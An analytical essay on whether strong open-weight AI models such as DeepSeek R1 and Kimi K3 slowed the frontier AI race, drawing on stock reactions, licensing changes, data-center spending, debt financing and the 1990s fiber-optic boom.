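Meta released the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023 and became the best-known American supporter of open models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first frontier model and its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) interpreted the decision as a sign that Meta could no longer risk sharing its innovations while trying to catch up.

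Meta partly reversed course in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, under a license that lets many developers use it free but limits commercial use. Three days earlier, however, the company had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, which fits the idea that developers become less open near the frontier. Patience observes that neither model brings Meta any money directly, and it is unclear how long Meta's shareholders will accept that.

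Licenses have become more restrictive too. Moonshot's K2.6 license required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. The K3 license requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue in any twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold comically low because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

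Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report that Exploring ChatGPT cites. A host that pays Moonshot 30% and spends 70 cents on computing has to charge at least a dollar to break even. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter soon after its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price for input. If K3's hosts can't compete on price as DeepSeek-V3's sixteen hosts did, K3 puts less pressure on Anthropic's prices than a model that hosts could use for free.

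Other Chinese developers have moved in the same direction. Alibaba releases some models first, or only, through its API, according to Alderson. BestHub reports that MiniMax limited free use of its M2.7 model to non-commercial purposes. It attributes the change to cloud companies that were selling cheap coding plans built on open models. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licenses more permissive.

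Governments could also cut off the supply of open models. US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Astral Codex Ten predicts that open weights probably won't last, because governments will ban them after the first serious attack that uses an open model. The Chinese government, however, could keep funding open models as industrial policy even if they never made a profit. Artzi thinks such support is likely but hard to measure from outside. It would make the supply more durable, but also dependent on China's strategy in its contest with the United States.

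Closed developers may also be funding part of open models' progress. If open models depend heavily on distillation, as American officials believe, they can't improve for long without better closed models to learn from. Free models that cut closed developers' research budgets would then slow their own progress too.

Nobody can take back downloaded weights, but models become less competitive as they age. If all open releases stopped and the frontier kept up its recent pace, the gap between open models and the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow from about 8 points to about 23 within a year, and closed developers could charge for most of that difference.

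## What companies did after strong open models appeared

Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, have come close enough to the leading models to alarm investors. If open models calm the race, the companies that build AI and those that pay for it should have become more cautious afterwards.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone copy and reuse it. R1 was a reasoning model that roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, on math and science tests. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1-preview.

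DeepSeek also reported that training the underlying model had cost only $5.576 million, compared with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and Taboga notes that later analysts doubted the company's claims.

Most of the market reaction came a week after the release, once usage figures and outside analyses had spread. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors reasoned that if a developer could train a model this good for so little money, demand for chips would be lower than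 they had assumed.

That reasoning is about cost, and it would also have applied if DeepSeek had kept the weights private and sold access cheaply. R1 therefore can't show what openness alone does to the market.

### Kimi K3

K3 is a better test in this respect because it was open but lacked the deep discounts of Moonshot's earlier releases, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. The model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That put it third, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On one test of long office projects, only Fable 5 did better. Moonshot conceded in *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* that users would still notice a gap between K3 and the two leaders.

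Heavy users could pay less than K3's list price of $3 per million tokens of input. Moonshot charged $0.30 for input that its servers had recently processed, and it said such input made up over 90% of the total in coding work. At 90%, the average price of input would be $0.57. Running K3 independently was a much bigger undertaking, since Moonshot recommended clusters of at least 64 AI chips.

This time the markets reacted immediately. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% that Friday, although MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K3 as adding to a selloff in technology shares that was already under way. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by July 27 and did, as Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* reports. Nobody outside Moonshot could download the model when share prices fell, so investors were reacting to a strong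 new competitor and its promise to release the weights.

### Which shares fell

In October 2026, Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the two reactions. For R1 he measured the change from the close of trading on January 24 to the close on January 27, and for K3 he used July 15 to July 17.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
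| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after K3, but different companies took the worst losses. According to Taboga, R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of making AI, which hurt companies that sell chips. K3 only added another supplier at a price others already charged. This hurt companies that had little to sell except a model of similar quality, such as Zhipu, which had offered the strongest open model until K3 arrived. Alibaba and Tencent publish good open models too, but they also have other large businesses, and their shares fell by only about 1%.

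Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares while fighting between the United States and Iran flared up again. He also took his dates from market commentary on when markets reacted, so the R1 period was almost certain to contain a large fall. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are even less reliable. Neither company had listed its shares, so the figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may have been trading.

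Even so, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that open models mainly threaten the leaders' profits. Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, when they should have fallen by more if investors had thought that K3 greatly reduced what the company could earn. The heaviest losses were at two companies that release open models themselves. A strong open model may first make it harder for other open developers to raise money, which would leave fewer of them to compete with Anthropic later.

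### Spending on data centers and chips

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centers that AI developers use. They spent $359 billion on capital projects in 2025 and at the start of 2026 planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). They made the 2026 plans about a year after R1 was released, so they had time to take it into account.

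K3 made no obvious difference either. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined spending guidance for the year at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Between those dates, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

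Spending has also stayed close to the trend from before R1. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. At that rate, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. The four companies' October plans come close to that total even without Oracle, though Epoch measures spending somewhat differently.

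These companies build for many customers, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's own spending is more direct evidence about the frontier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing for 2026.

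Growth in AI chip sales slowed a year before R1 appeared, too early for R1 to be the cause. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Growth may have slowed further since R1, but Epoch AI says that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. By contrast, Somala and You (2026) found in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between those quarters.

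Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, which need fast memory and connections between chips as well as raw computing power. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

### Borrowing to build

The four big companies used to pay for their data centers easily out of what they earned. By Fitzgerald's figures, their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following twelve months. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

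Large technology companies are borrowing more to pay for AI. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. One example of circular financing is the cloud companies' investment in Anthropic, which pays much of the money back to them for computing.

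Lenders were evidently still willing to fund AI nearly two years after R1. The Bank expects the industry to need even more money in 2027. It also reports that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly, so lenders may not stay willing.

### Releases, prices and free American models

Closed developers kept releasing stronger models after K3. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had passed GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index, above the pre-Astra trend.

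Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in response to K3, because training a large model takes months. At most, K3 could have changed the release date. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but he found no public evidence for it. OpenAI delayed Astra in August for safety reasons, so K3 did not make every developer release its next model as soon as possible. Any effect on how fast developers train will show up in models they began after July.

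After R1 appeared, OpenAI's prices fell and Anthropic's rose. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1-preview when R1 came out, and eighteen months later it charged $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, the price of Anthropic's strongest model rose from $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $10 for Claude Fable 5. The new models are far better, so a customer may still get more for a dollar. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But judging by its prices, Anthropic doesn't seem to be in a price war with DeepSeek.

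American companies also released open models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the gpt-oss family, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and designed them to run on modest hardware, including the graphics chips in home computers. Taboga compares this with how software companies responded to the spread of free software in the 1990s. Microsoft, for example, first fought Linux and later sold services built on it. He also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models, although both families existed before R1. OpenAI and Google gave away small models but kept selling their best ones, so they could compete for customers who wanted free weights and still keep most of their revenue. This was a sensible response to competition, and it didn't require them to slow AI development.

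### Why cheaper AI can lead to more spending

Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, although the investors who sold its shares in January 2025 had assumed that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Economists call this kind of outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

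When AI gets cheaper, total spending on it can rise or fall, depending on how much more customers use it. If the price of an answer from an AI model falls from 10 cents to 1 cent and customers ask for five times as many answers, they spend half as much as before. If they ask for twenty times as many, they spend twice as much.

AI customers seem to have responded very strongly. Taboga estimates that total use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold, even as their share fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, but Emberson and Sevilla (2026) also found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that worldwide demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

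This growth makes total spending a poor measure of racing. The totals include data centers that run DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models for customers as well as those that train the next Claude. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and that open-weight models probably account for some of the rest. Successful open models could therefore increase capital spending even while the leaders slowed down.

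The leaders don't seem to have slowed down, though. Anthropic's filing implies that it spent roughly $6 billion on computing other than serving customers, mostly research, in the first half of 2026. That is more than the estimated $4.1 billion it spent on computing for research and development in all of 2025. The money may have come from customer demand, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic spent so much of it on new models.

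### How large a hidden effect could be

The published figures can't show whether open models reduced spending, because nobody can observe what these companies would have spent without them. For example, if the four large companies would have spent $900 billion in 2026 without open models, instead of about $730 billion, then open models reduced their spending by almost a fifth.

A much larger effect is hard to believe. If open models halved spending in 2026, the companies would have spent about $1.46 trillion without them, four times their 2025 spending. Chipmakers and builders could hardly have supplied that much so quickly. The spending figures are therefore strong evidence that open models don't calm the race a lot within a year or two, but they can't rule out a modest effect.

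Chip shortages could also hide any effect of open models on sales. When buyers want more chips than manufacturers can make, another buyer replaces any developer that drops out, so sales stay the same until no one is left waiting. Long contracts delay any response as well. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and could not quickly back out of all of them.

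### The fiber-optic boom

American telecommunications companies showed that construction can continue long after competition has ruined its returns. A 1996 law opened the industry to more competition, and WorldCom, Qwest, Level 3, Global Crossing and others laid fiber-optic cable across the country, often along similar routes and with borrowed money. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but in 1998 researchers at AT&T found that it was doubling only about once a year.

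Meanwhile, new equipment let each strand of fiber carry many times more data, so capacity grew even faster than the amount of cable. The price of sending data over long distances collapsed, and most of the new fiber sat unused. Each company still had reasons to keep building, because a cable costs little to operate once it is in the ground, and a company with a bigger network could hope to outlast its rivals.

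The boom ended when investors stopped funding it. Telecommunications shares began to fall in 2000, and companies that needed new loans to repay old ones could not get them. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom filed that July, after revealing a huge accounting fraud, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. Other companies bought the cables cheaply and could then carry internet traffic for much less.

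Open models could likewise have no visible effect on AI spending for years, then a sudden one when lenders lose confidence. But the telecommunications companies had more capacity than they could sell, while AI companies in 2026 didn't have enough to meet demand. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued from Anthropic's example that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power.

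An AI crash might also leave less behind, because fiber stays useful for decades, while Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. If lenders stopped paying for new chips, the existing ones would soon lose much of their value, and developers could not keep expanding by buying bankrupt competitors' data centers. That would slow the race considerably, but only after companies had spent several more years building at full speed. A slowdown in 2030 would do little to reassure people who expect AI to start improving itself by 2028.
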